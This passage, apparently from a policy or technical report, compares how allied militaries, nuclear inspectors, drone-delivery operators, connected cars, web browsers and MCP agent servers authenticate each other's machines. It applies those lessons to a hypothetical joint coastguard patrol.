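The US government's Federal Bridge covers a smaller community than the passport directory, but its members are examined more closely. The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to federal agencies, operates the bridge and protects its key. A committee of agencies decides whom to admit.

Many defence contractors connect through CertiPath, a commercial bridge for the aerospace and defence industry that cross-certified with the Federal Bridge in 2006. When a contractor's engineer logs in to an agency's website, the agency's software may have to build this path:

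engineer → contractor's issuer → CertiPath → Federal Bridge → agency's root

An applicant submits its certificate policy, which describes how it checks people's identities, stores keys and handles revocation. Reviewers compare this with the bridge's policy, clause by clause. An independent auditor checks that the applicant follows its policy, engineers test whether the certificates work, and both sides sign an agreement. Members then need regular audits to stay connected.

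The comparison solves a small version of the translation problem between A and B. A contractor and the government may have different names for the same level of assurance, such as one that requires the private key never to leave a smart card. The bridge records in the cross-certificate which of its own levels each of the contractor's levels matches, so an agency's software can require a level without being programmed with the contractor's name for it. This works because people have agreed on a few levels beforehand. Doing the same for every act a drone can perform would be much harder.

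Not every agency has to accept a contractor that has been admitted to the bridge. The Department of Defense tests outside certificate issuers before adding them to its own approved list. Each system's owner then decides which certificate holders get an account and what they may do.

The recorded failures come mainly from having too many possible certificate paths. For a defence employee's certificate, some Windows computers chose a path that led through the bridge instead of ending at the department's own root, so programs rejected genuine certificates. The Pentagon's information technology agency then distributed a tool that deleted the unwanted cross-certificates from its users' computers.

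In a more serious case, a cross-certificate from the certificate company Symantec extended trust to people who had not agreed to it. From 2011 to 2016, it connected the bridge to a root that web browsers accepted. Without any stolen keys or forged signatures, a browser could then accept website certificates from issuers behind the bridge, although those issuers had never met the browser makers' requirements. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lists this among Symantec's failings.

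A and B could create such a path without noticing. For example, if B connected its root to a trade bridge for port services, companies behind that bridge might be able to authenticate to B's drones. B should set path and naming limits, test its drones with certificates they should reject, and repeat the test whenever any partner adds a cross-certificate.

The method of admission would suit the two coastguards and C, who could compare policies in peacetime and exchange audits each year. But the method depends on the auditors. All members of the Federal Bridge deal with one government, which can end their contracts if they fail an audit. A has no such power over B, and both may refuse to let foreign auditors inspect the rooms where they keep their keys.

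### Friend or foe

Military aircraft identify each other within a second or so, and often without any human decision. A radar operator's equipment sends a challenge c by radio. The aircraft's transponder, a device that answers automatically, computes a response from the challenge and a secret key k that all the allies share:

r = F(k, c)

The ground equipment also computes r and compares its result with the aircraft's. In Mode 4, the encrypted mode that NATO used for decades, the transponder encoded the response in the timing of its reply. Its successor, Mode 5, has stronger encryption and can also transmit the aircraft's position and an individual identifier.

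National and NATO cryptographic offices distribute the keys, which typically change every day, and each state loads them into its own equipment. The alliance admits a partner by giving it approved devices and the current keys. The other states cannot revoke one partner's copy of the keys and leave the rest working, so to exclude a partner they stop sending it new keys and wait for the current ones to expire, or they all change keys at once.

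A correct reply shows only that the transponder has the key, not that the pilot is loyal or that the aircraft is where it should be. A captured transponder answers correctly until its keys expire. An enemy who can send valid challenges can also locate friendly aircraft, because they reveal their positions when they answer. American fighters in the Vietnam War used a device called Combat Tree to trigger the transponders of North Vietnamese aircraft, which made the aircraft easier to find. Encrypted challenges prevent this as long as the enemy has no key.

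Silence is much harder to interpret. The aircraft may be hostile, but its transponder may also be broken, switched off, hidden behind a wing or loaded with yesterday's key. Suppose 100 aircraft approach a battery, of which 98 are friendly and two are hostile, and the hostile ones never give a correct reply. If a share f of the friendly aircraft also fails to reply, the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile is

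2 / (2 + 98f)

| Friendly aircraft that fail to reply | Silent friendly aircraft, on average | Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.98 | 67 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 4.9 | 29 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 19.6 | 9 per cent |

Even with very reliable transponders, a third of the silent aircraft in this example are friendly, because friendly aircraft far outnumber hostile ones, as they did over Iraq in 2003.

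On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, which the board considered far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery interrogated the Tornado and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

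The board found no evidence that the Tornado had answered any interrogation during its flight, and thought the most likely explanation was a power failure in the aircraft's identification equipment. The battery could have tried Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted mode, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a neighbouring battery for contact with headquarters and did not have the full picture of the airspace. The board believed that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

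In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that Mode 4 had worked very poorly in the war. Exercises had already exposed the problem, so commanders had some warning that a missing reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

A more recent inquiry concerns a mistake within a single navy. In December 2025 the US Navy released its investigation into the cruiser *Gettysburg*, which had shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea a year earlier and fired at a second one. The cruiser fired even though it shared procedures and keys with both aircraft, which came from the carrier it was protecting. The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given all the information available. They also criticised the lack of joint training and cohesion in the carrier group, and the failure of the cruiser's watch team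 to challenge the mistake forcefully enough.

If drone 20 cannot authenticate C's planner, it should refuse the planner's order, which is usually safe, but it should not conclude that the boat relaying the order is hostile. B would need other evidence for that, such as a radar track, a report from A or repeated dangerous manoeuvres. Before launch, A and B need to test every identification mode with each other's machines and give each machine a way to report that its own transponder has failed.

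Shared alliance keys would be a poor choice for routine orders between the fleets, for the same reasons that group authentication would be. A shared key might still work for a quick first check in the air, as long as it gives access to nothing else.

### Mission networks and uncrewed systems

Allies need to exchange much more than replies that identify them as friendly, and in Afghanistan their separate networks made this difficult. From 2010 they connected these networks to form the Afghanistan Mission Network. NATO and its partners later used this experience to develop Federated Mission Networking, a set of common specifications for building such a network for each new operation.

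A state with its own equipment connects its national network to the others. A state with less equipment can use an extension of a partner's network or have its staff work as users on that network. Each operation has joining, membership and exit instructions, which set out the services, security settings and tests. States can therefore keep their own certificate issuers and exchange root certificates for one mission. The exit instructions are as important as the others because, without them, a departing state's keys will stay in its partners' machines.

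Such networks have traditionally run at what the military calls "system high", where everyone on the network has clearance for the most sensitive material on it. Once inside, a user faces few further identity checks. "Zero trust" designs check each request separately, wherever it comes from. The change affects STANAG 4559, NATO's standard for sharing intelligence and surveillance data. (A STANAG is an agreement by member states to implement a common standard.)

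*Securing Interfaces of a Multinational Standard with Technical Specifications for Data Sharing* (Hagemann, Schwarz and Essendorfer) examines how a data-sharing standard used by several states could authenticate users and decide what they may see. It compares methods ranging from Basic Auth, in which a program sends a name and password with each request, to OpenID Connect, which uses tokens. The evidence comes from case studies and multinational exercises. The main difficulties were old systems that did not support the newer methods, the need for states to agree on compatible settings, and the effects of the wider network.

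These are mostly coordination problems. Two states can implement OpenID Connect correctly and still fail to connect because one expects a field that the other does not send. A and B should therefore test complete exchanges between their actual servers, including one with an expired token and one with a revoked partner, rather than only confirming that both support the same standard.

States have made more progress on common message formats for uncrewed vessels than on common permissions. STANAG 4817 specifies how command systems and uncrewed maritime vehicles of different states exchange reports and tasks. NATO tried it at sea in June 2025 with Task Force X Baltic, an experiment in using uncrewed systems against underwater threats. Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* (2025) describes how vehicles sent their positions and contacts in a common format through a test command network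 to Mainsail, a NATO tool that looks for unusual behaviour around undersea cables and pipelines. Several command posts received the resulting picture. The standard was still awaiting ratification in October 2025.

The experiment shows that vehicles from different suppliers can contribute to one shared picture, which is a large part of what A and B need. But a common format does not authenticate the sender of a report or authorise a task, so the Baltic results are not evidence for authentication between states that distrust each other. NATO's aims for autonomous systems include both interoperable "systems of systems" and security measures against new threats, which leaves the choice of mechanism open.

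Underwater vehicles are a harder case. A consortium led by the Swedish company Saab planned to demonstrate an undersea network at the REPMUS exercise in September 2026. According to Scott's *NATO looks to enable an 'Internet of Things' for unmanned ASW* (anti-submarine warfare), the network is meant to transfer data securely between many vehicles and sensors over a wide area of ocean, with a common digital backbone for command and data exchange. Scott wrote before the trial, so his article is evidence only of what the consortium intended.

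Sound carries data through water slowly. JANUS, NATO's standard for underwater acoustic messages, sends roughly 80 bits a second. A common type of digital signature is 64 bytes (512 bits) long and would take 6.4 seconds to send. Lassfolk and Kari's authentication fields, at about 130 bytes, would take 13 seconds, during which the vehicle would reveal its position and keep others off the channel. Designers could use short tags made with keys shared by two vehicles, and use full signatures only at the surface. The tags would protect messages in the water but, like macaroons, would be poor evidence in a dispute.

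### Nuclear monitoring

Investigators of a collision need data that both states accept, and nuclear inspectors have had the same need for much longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) places cameras, seals and radiation sensors in nuclear plants to confirm that states do not divert material to weapons. The equipment runs for months in a building that the inspected state controls, so the IAEA must assume that someone may try to replace the pictures. The state wants to be sure that the equipment does not collect secrets unrelated to the inspection or produce false evidence against it.

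Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States analysed this conflict in *How to Insure that Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988), for sensors that would monitor a treaty on the territory of a distrusted state. The possible solutions can be compared by what each side is able to forge or hide:

| Protection for the sensor's data | What the inspector gains | What remains unsafe |
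|---|---|---|
| Encrypt everything with the inspector's secret key | The host cannot forge data | The host cannot see what the sensor sends out |
| Leave data readable and add a tag made with the inspector's secret key | The host can read the data but not forge them | The inspector could forge data and blame the host |
| Leave data readable and add a digital signature | Both sides and outsiders can check the data | Whoever built the sensor may have kept the private key |

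One way to close the last gap is to give the sensor two signing devices, one from each side, and accept only data that carry both signatures. Neither side can then forge a record alone, even if it has secretly kept a copy of its own key. The host can still stop its device from signing, but the missing signature will be visible.

Modern IAEA cameras sign their images inside a sealed housing designed to show tampering, and can encrypt them for transmission. Inspectors verify the signatures, examine the housing and seals, and look for gaps in the sequence of images. A signature protects an image only after the camera has made it, so someone could still hold a photograph in front of the lens. Inspectors therefore compare the images with radiation readings, plant records and their own visits.

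Under a joint-use arrangement, the IAEA shares equipment with another inspectorate. Its main partners include the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, and ABACC, which Argentina and Brazil set up to inspect each other's plants. The partners agree on who buys, installs and repairs the equipment, which seals each applies and how each gets the data. Under their legal agreements, they should avoid duplicating work, but each must reach its own conclusions. If Euratom declares a recording genuine, the IAEA must still be able to check that itself.

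Sometimes the plant operator already has a suitable instrument and nobody wants to install a second one. For these cases, Sandia and the European Commission developed a prototype called the Enhanced Data Authentication System. It copies the signal close to the instrument and signs the copy for the inspector, while the original continues to the operator's computer for the operator's own use. Later changes in that computer do not alter the inspector's copy. Where the signal is copied matters, because the inspector's device will sign a signal even if someone has already falsified it upstream.

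Drone 20 could carry a similar recorder. A and B would each supply a signing chip, and a branch near the altitude sensor would send readings to the recorder before B's flight software could change them. Both states would inspect and seal the recorder before launch. This would give A better evidence than B's signature alone and protect B from records that A had invented. It would also add weight and require B to accept a foreign chip in its aircraft, which B may refuse if the drone also does military work. A's chip would therefore have to receive only the agreed readings and have no radio or connection to the controls.

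The IAEA's experience in Iran shows the limit of such equipment. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency access to certain recordings, though the cameras kept running. After an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj that June, inspectors found one camera destroyed and could not recover its storage medium. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras. The agency concluded that it could not restore a continuous account of Iran's centrifuge production.

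A signature could not have filled that gap, because the inspected state controlled the building and the stored data. B would have the same control over a recorder that returned to its depot. A could reduce its dependence on B by having the recorder send signed copies of its records to A's boats during the flight, encrypted so that A could open them only with B's consent or a court order. The partners would also have to agree beforehand what happens if the copies stop arriving. For instance, B's drones could lose access to A's boat positions until inspectors from both states have examined the recorder.

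## What civil systems shared by many operators show

In some civil systems, machines that belong to competitors already act on each other's data with no person in between. Delivery drones in Texas plan their routes around a rival's flights, some cars warn other makers' cars of hazards, and web browsers accept certificates from dozens of competing issuers. These systems provide a record of many automatic decisions, which military and diplomatic systems mostly lack. But each has a body that can exclude an operator for breaking the rules, and no body has that power over A and B.

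### A flight plan in shared airspace

The ASTM standard F3548 lets drone operators compare flight plans before take-off. Each operator files its plans through a service supplier, which may be its own software or another company's. Suppliers find each other's plans through a shared discovery service, which uses software from the open-source project InterUSS.

Suppose Flytrex wants to make a delivery in Little Elm, near Dallas, where its competitor Wing has already filed a flight. The times and heights here are invented, but the steps follow the interface that ASTM has defined:

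1. Flytrex's supplier gets a token from an authorisation server. The token names the supplier, one role (here, coordinating flight plans) and the discovery service's address. It expires within an hour.
2. The supplier asks the discovery service which plans exist in that area between 14:04 and 14:10. The answer contains a reference to Wing's plan and the web address of Wing's supplier, but not the route.
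3. With a second token, made out for Wing's server, the supplier downloads the details. Wing will use the air between 60 and 90 metres from 14:00 to 14:06. The details include a version number that changes whenever Wing changes the plan.
4. Flytrex wanted 80 to 110 metres from 14:04, so the plans overlap for two minutes in a layer ten metres deep. The plans have equal priority and Wing filed first, so Flytrex has to give way. Its supplier delays the flight until 14:06.
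5. The supplier files the new plan with the discovery service, together with the version number of Wing's plan.
6. The discovery service accepts the plan and returns a list of suppliers that have subscribed to news about the area. Flytrex's supplier sends each of them the details.

The version numbers stop two suppliers from claiming the same air at the same moment. If V is the set of current version numbers for all relevant plans in the area, and K is the set that the supplier submits, the service accepts a plan only if

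V ⊆ K

Suppose two suppliers both find the area empty and file plans at the same time. The service processes one plan first and gives it a version number. The other supplier's K does not contain that number, so the service refuses its plan until that supplier has read the first one. This check serves the same purpose for airspace as an atomic reservation does for a budget.

The check proves that a supplier has obtained the current version of every relevant plan, but not that its own flight avoids them. A dishonest supplier could download Wing's plan, submit the right version number and file an overlapping flight. Suppliers must be able to export their messages and planning attempts in a common log format, which would help any later investigation. Before suppliers go live, automated tests check for simpler faults. For example, InterUSS creates plans under different credentials and then tries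 to change one without authorisation.

The tokens identify companies, not aircraft. Anyone who steals a token can use it until it expires, but only on the server it was issued for, so Wing could not use a token it received from Flytrex to impersonate Flytrex on another server. According to ASTM, a regulator can also limit a supplier to some of the standard's roles, such as closing airspace or receiving and processing closures.

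This would have helped in the search. When B closed the northern water to make room for its helicopter, it could have published the closure through the discovery service. C's planner, if it had the role of processing closures, would then have had to submit the closure's version number to file a flight there. The drone would still need its own check, since a planner could send it an order without filing a plan.

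First come, first served could also let an operator keep rivals out of the best airspace by filing flights it may never make. ASTM's planned *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management* covers priority, pre-emption, negotiation and fairness. A and B would need such rules from the first day, because a rescue flight should be able to displace a survey flight filed earlier.

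### Results from Dallas

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervises the Texas flights but leaves the daily coordination to industry. In July 2024 the FAA authorised Wing and another delivery company, Zipline, to operate in the same airspace without keeping their drones in sight. Flytrex and Wing began regular overlapping flights in May 2025.

The best figures come from a Flytrex announcement reported in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026). In January and February 2026, Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 flights in overlapping airspace at Little Elm and Wylie. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, for more than ten hours a day, and daily flights more than tripled from January to February. In Wylie, a Wing site is only 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's area. Flytrex reported no airspace conflicts.

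Even if the count is right, 8,000 flights without a conflict are compatible with a true conflict rate of up to about one in 2,700, assuming that flights are independent. Flytrex did not say how many plans the system had to change, so it is hard to tell how often the drones would have come close without it. The result is good evidence that competitors' software can coordinate routine flights every day, but it does not show that the system can resist attack, since both companies wanted it to work and neither gained from lying about a route.

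Joining takes too long to be done during a rescue. Butterworth-Hayes, in *One year on*, describes a 60-day process for new suppliers with an automatic 30-day extension, and some applicants missed even the extended deadline. Changing the governance agreement takes 90 days. Suppliers that detect conflicts between plans must also give the regulator a report from an accepted automated test, according to the FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*. Automated tests proved effective for checking suppliers' software in a field test in 2022 and 2023, according to the FAA's *UFT Final Report*. The programme had 13 participants after one year, and McNabb gives 17 for January 2026.

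Butterworth-Hayes reports no major safety incidents in that first year, but system failures at some suppliers during the qualification stage stopped others from getting new flights approved. People in the industry told him this was very rare and that they fixed it quickly.

The filing rule can cause this kind of failure. If Wing's server stops responding, Flytrex's supplier cannot get the version number of Wing's plan, which it needs to file nearby. The standard therefore provides for an arbiter that can declare an unresponsive supplier "down". At sea, servers would lose contact much more often than in Dallas. A and B would have to agree who may declare the other's supplier down, because whoever has that power can stop the other side from filing flights.

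The discovery service could have become another point of control. *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* (Rios, 2024) explains that its designers wanted several organisations to host it jointly, partly for robustness and partly to avoid choosing a single host. Each organisation runs a synchronised copy and should get the same answer from any of them. The two coastguards could each host a copy of one shared service. If each insisted on its own service, they would have to link the two, which Rios compares to prisoners in different cells playing chess by calling out their moves. This can work, but the two services' records may stop matching.

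The coordination covers only those who take part, and helicopter pilots do not normally file plans with these suppliers. The regulator's proposed rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight would in some places require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the final rule was due by 7 December 2026 and had been under White House review since July. B's helicopter crew could not rely on such a rule during a rescue, so B's drones need sensors that detect aircraft outside the system.

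### What Remote ID proves

A drone that files no plan may still identify itself by Remote ID, a short radio broadcast that works like a number plate. Under American rules, most drones that need registration must transmit an identifier, their position, height and speed, the time, and the position of the control station or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the broadcast.

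The rules do not require the drone to sign the broadcast. A receiver therefore has no proof that the information in it is true or that the identifier belongs to that drone. Hobbyists have published software that makes a cheap radio board broadcast signals for drones that do not exist. Someone could copy the identifier of B's drone 20 and transmit it from a fishing boat, and A's machines could not detect the deception from the broadcast alone.

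The IETF has published a remedy that lets a drone's identifier contain part of a hash of its public key, so that a receiver can check a signature against the identifier. A registry signs a statement that it has registered the drone, and a receiver that already holds the registry's public key can verify this offline. The main difficulty is the size of the signature. It takes up 64 bytes, but an older type of Bluetooth broadcast carries a 25-byte message, so the drone has to spread the signature over at least three messages and the receiver has to receive all of them.

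In 2026 Butler and colleagues wrote that researchers and industry still need to establish identity tags for drones and the key infrastructure behind them. They expect drone applications without mature security to remain mostly limited to single operators and low-stakes tasks.

Even a signed broadcast would not authorise anything. It could help A's boat link a drone to a registered operator, and A could then compare the claimed position with radar. It would not give A a way to make the drone leave. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, found few ways to enforce a temporary flight restriction on an ordinary commercial drone if its user ignores the restriction or an attacker has taken control.

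### Certificates for connected cars

A connected car broadcasts its position, speed and direction about ten times a second so that other cars can avoid it. Receivers must verify that a genuine car sent the message, but they do not need to identify which car. If each car always signed its messages with the same key, anyone with a few roadside receivers could track its driver around town.

The American solution, the Security Credential Management System, came from a group of carmakers working with the US Department of Transportation. A car gets about 20 certificates for each week, none of which contains its identity, and switches between them every few minutes. It can store up to three years' supply:

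20 × 52 × 3 = 3,120 certificates

The design divides the knowledge needed to trace a car among several authorities:

| Authority | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Which car is asking for certificates | What the certificates contain |
| Certificate authority | What each certificate contains | Which car receives it |
| Each of two linkage authorities | Half of the secret that links one car's certificates | The other half |

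The certificates also list which kinds of message a vehicle may send. For example, a fire engine's certificate can permit it to request a green light, while an ordinary car's does not.

When a car receives a message that cannot be true, such as one that puts another vehicle where the receiving car is, it can send a signed report to a misbehaviour authority. That authority compares reports and decides whether to revoke the sender's certificates. A malicious car has 20 valid certificates at once, so it could pose as 20 witnesses against an innocent car. The misbehaviour authority can therefore ask the linkage authorities whether several reports came from the same car.

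Revoking 3,120 certificates one by one would make the list far too long. Instead, the two linkage authorities each start with a secret seed for the car, s₁ and s₂, and compute a new seed every week by hashing the old one:

s₁(i + 1) = H(s₁(i))

s₂(i + 1) = H(s₂(i))

In simplified form, certificate j for week i carries the label

label(i, j) = F(s₁(i), j) ⊕ F(s₂(i), j)

F is a keyed function whose results are unpredictable without the seed, and ⊕ combines the two results bit by bit. To revoke a car in week 40, the misbehaviour authority publishes s₁(40) and s₂(40). Every other car can then compute all of that car's labels from week 40 onward, and will ignore messages that carry them. Nobody can compute the labels for earlier weeks, because that would mean reversing the hash, so the driver's earlier journeys stay private.

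A and B could adapt this to hide patrol patterns from each other. Their drones would use changing certificates, and each state would run one linkage authority. After a collision, the two states could jointly identify the drone and its later messages, but neither state alone could trace the other's aircraft. But either state could block an investigation by refusing to reveal its half. A neutral party would therefore have to hold both halves, as with sealed logs.

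Electors vote on which top-level issuers cars should trust. The American design has several electors, and every car stores their public keys. Cars accept or reject a root certificate when enough electors sign a decision to do so. The electors can also vote out an elector whose key has been stolen.

The European Commission signs a central list of approved root certificates, which cars use to check vehicles enrolled by other countries' authorities. To exclude a misbehaving car, the authorities stop issuing it new short-lived certificates. They do not publish a revocation list for the ones it already has. European policy lets a car store certificates for up to three months, so a misbehaving car could keep sending valid messages for that long.

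These systems have been used much less than their detailed designs suggest. In 2017 the US road safety agency proposed requiring this equipment in new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. New York's pilot project, one of the largest in the country, equipped about 3,000 vehicles. In Europe, Volkswagen has fitted the technology to its Golf since 2019 and has put more than a million equipped cars on the road. In 2019 EU governments blocked a regulation that would have set binding common rules, mainly because they disagreed over which radio technology to use. The exchange of certificates between makers works in daily traffic, but no one on either continent has yet shown that misbehaviour reports can be used to identify and remove hostile cars on a large scale.

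### DigiNotar and the power of browsers

Web certificates have been used far more widely and have faced far more serious attacks. A browser contains a list of root issuers it accepts, and in 2011 almost any issuer on that list could certify any website. That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and produced at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's addresses.

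DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July. It revoked the false certificates it had found, but did not warn the public and missed the one for Google. At the end of August an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys allowed for Google's sites. By then about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had contacted a Google site that presented the false certificate. Whoever held the certificate's private key could have read those users' email.

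Investigators from the security company Fox-IT found that the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, so nobody could be sure how many false certificates existed, and revoking only the known ones was not enough. Within days, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

The removal also hurt innocent users, because the Dutch government used DigiNotar for its own websites. Mozilla at first exempted the government's certificates, then withdrew the exemption. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request, so that officials could replace certificates before their services failed. A state that removes C's root during a search would face the same problem, and should have a second issuer ready for essential machines.

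Public transparency logs have since made false certificates much easier to discover. In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had created certificates for Google's domain without permission. Symantec said it had made 23 improper test certificates, but Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec eventually reported over 2,600. This search of public records took days, whereas the false Google certificate in the DigiNotar case went undiscovered for seven weeks, and its discovery depended on one user's browser.

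The logs would be much less effective if nobody enforced their use. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack signed promises from recognised logs to record them. An intruder like the one who broke into DigiNotar must now either publish a false certificate where its victim can find it or use one that most browsers reject. The intruder may still deceive people with a published certificate until someone notices it.

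Browser makers also decide whether to keep trusting an issuer once evidence of its failures is public. Mozilla, Google and Apple dropped the Chinese issuer WoSign in 2016, partly because it had backdated certificates to avoid a ban on an outdated hash function. Google decided in 2017 to phase out Symantec's certificates and finished in October 2018. In 2024 it announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, an established North American issuer, after a series of compliance failures.

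These removals became less disruptive with practice. In Entrust's case, Chrome kept accepting certificates logged before a cut-off date and rejected later ones. It relied on the logs' timestamps because an issuer can backdate its certificates, as WoSign had done. B could phase out C the same way. For instance, B's drones would accept permissions from C that independent witnesses had recorded before noon and refuse later ones.

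The size of the certificate issuer influenced how quickly browsers acted. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, a small issuer, within days. Symantec served so many websites that Google gave those sites well over a year to change supplier.

States cannot always overrule browser makers. In 2019 Kazakhstan's government told citizens to install a root certificate that would let it read their encrypted traffic. Google, Mozilla and Apple programmed their browsers to reject it, even where users had installed it. Few states would let a private foreign company decide which certificates their coastguard's drones accept.

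### What a group of states would lack

All three systems give machines narrow permissions in formats that every participant's software understands, and all three have somebody who can exclude a participant:

| System | What a credential allows | Longest normal validity | Who can exclude an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone traffic in the US | One role at one server | 1 hour | The aviation regulator |
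| Connected cars in the US | Stated kinds of message | About 1 week | The misbehaviour authority for a car; the electors for a root |
| Web certificates | Proving control of named websites | 200 days, if issued since March 2026 | A few browser makers |

States can agree on formats, as they have for passports and uncrewed vessels. Narrow permissions are harder to copy from civil systems, because none of these systems lets one operator command another's machine. Wing's flight plan cannot move a Flytrex drone, and a car that receives a warning still controls its own braking. To let C's planner send B's drone somewhere, B needs detailed limits like those in its grant to A, and the civil systems offer little experience with such limits. A and B could avoid much of the problem by having C's planner request a search of an area and letting B's software choose the drone and the route.

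A group of states would lack, above all, an enforcer. The American regulator can withdraw its acceptance from Wing, and Wing has to recognise the regulator's authority. No authority stands above both A and B. Each can decide which roots its own machines accept, as a browser maker does, but that protects only its own fleet. If B removes C's root and A does not, C's planner can still direct A's boats, and those boats may pass the planner's requests on to B under their own names.

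Voting by electors would give a larger group some power to act together. In a patrol of four states where expulsion requires three votes, three states could expel a fourth that issues false certificates, unless one of them sided with it. With only two states, neither can outvote the other, so they can only separate. Separating would also harm them more than removing a certificate authority harms a browser maker. Google lost little when it removed DigiNotar, but B might lose half the boats in a rescue if it removed A.

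The states could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on evidence that triggers a limited suspension without a vote. Two contradictory log summaries signed with the same operator's key would be a good trigger, because the operator cannot blame them on a radio fault. That operator's machines would then lose access to imagery and positions but could still send distress calls and collision warnings. The remaining boats could keep searching while officials argued about the cause, as browser makers and certificate issuers do in public forums.

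## What surveys and measurements show about agents in use

Drone companies in Texas have to pass tests before they can exchange flight plans, but anyone can put a service for software agents on the internet. Many of these services use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a server offers agents tools such as a database search. B's drone gateway could be an MCP server, with one tool for moving a drone and another for requesting imagery. Researchers can directly measure how operators control agents' access by contacting public MCP servers and recording whether each one requires a credential.

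### Servers without authentication

The protocol began as a way to connect programs on one computer, and its first version, in November 2024, did not require authentication. Later versions describe how to use OAuth but do not require it.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for MCP servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They found 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. They checked a random sample of 100, and 99 were MCP servers.

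Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.6 per cent) offered their tools to anyone. Another 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 used a fixed token or key. A server that uses a fixed key admits anyone who holds it, so it cannot tell whether the caller is C's planner, a helper or someone who stole the key.

Diaconu and colleagues cite this study in their IETF draft to argue that organisations need verifiable information about each other's agents. The study shows that many servers check nothing, but not that their owners wanted to check other organisations' agents and lacked the means. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, exposed by mistake, from which anyone could retrieve over 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

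Other counts give very different results. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) combined eleven sources, including software directories and public certificate logs, and repeated the search four times in July 2026. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) took 179 addresses from two MCP directories and reached 76 of them. Censys, a company that sells data about internet-connected machines, reports its own scan in *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026).

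| Study | Where the researchers looked | Date of count | Servers reached | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two search engines for machines | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 3,233 (41 per cent) |
| Padilla | Eleven sources | 21 July 2026 | 464 | 106 (23 per cent) |
| Sohail | Two MCP directories | June 2025 | 76 | 7 (9 per cent) |
| Censys | Its own internet scan | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | Not reported |

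Padilla also reports that 91.8 per cent of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth. That figure includes servers protected by a fixed key, so it is not the share of open servers. Padilla left out servers that answered the opening message with a demand for authentication. Including them would lower both the 91.8 per cent and the 23 per cent in the table.

Sohail's low figure comes mostly from one hosting company, Smithery, which ran 56 of the 76 servers and requires a login for every server it hosts. None of the 56 was open. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, seven were open, ten asked for authentication and three failed to connect. Sohail acknowledges that careful operators may prefer such a host, so the host may not be the whole cause. Still, the result suggests that A should not leave the choice to each contractor. It could require C to run its agents on a platform that by default refuses requests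 without a credential.

### What the scans missed

The search engines that Zhou and colleagues used may miss servers on private networks, behind firewalls or behind content delivery networks, which relay traffic between a server and its visitors. The last group could be large, since Sohail found that 65 of the 76 servers from the directories used Cloudflare, one such network.

The missing servers could change the result considerably. Suppose there were 20,000 of them and 10 per cent were open. The share of open servers would then be

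(3,233 + 2,000) / (7,973 + 20,000) = 18.7 per cent

That is less than half the published figure. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the 40.6 per cent applies only to the MCP servers that these search engines list.

One operator can also run many servers, so a count of servers doesn't show how many operators there are. Censys found 177 services at one internet address, and 319 services that had identical tools but were each named after a different local area. Zhou and colleagues examined 1,118 of their OAuth servers more closely and discarded 387 as duplicates. An operator with many copies can therefore raise or lower the share of open servers, depending on how careful that operator is.

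The counts also change quickly. Censys counted 12,520 services four days after it began scanning and more than 21,000 eight days later, partly because its scanner was still finding servers that already existed. Of the 464 servers that Padilla reached on 21 July, 193 (41.6 per cent) no longer responded as MCP servers on 24 July, though some may have been switched off temporarily. This gives B a reason to identify C's agents by their keys rather than their network addresses, because an address may soon have a new owner.

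Scans reveal little about what an open server could do in practice. Censys found about 90 services offering tools with names such as "run_command" but did not run any of the tools, so some services may be harmless or may ask for a credential only when an agent uses the tool. One server appeared to expose a company's production database and its keys, but Censys concluded that it was probably a decoy for attackers or a made-up test.

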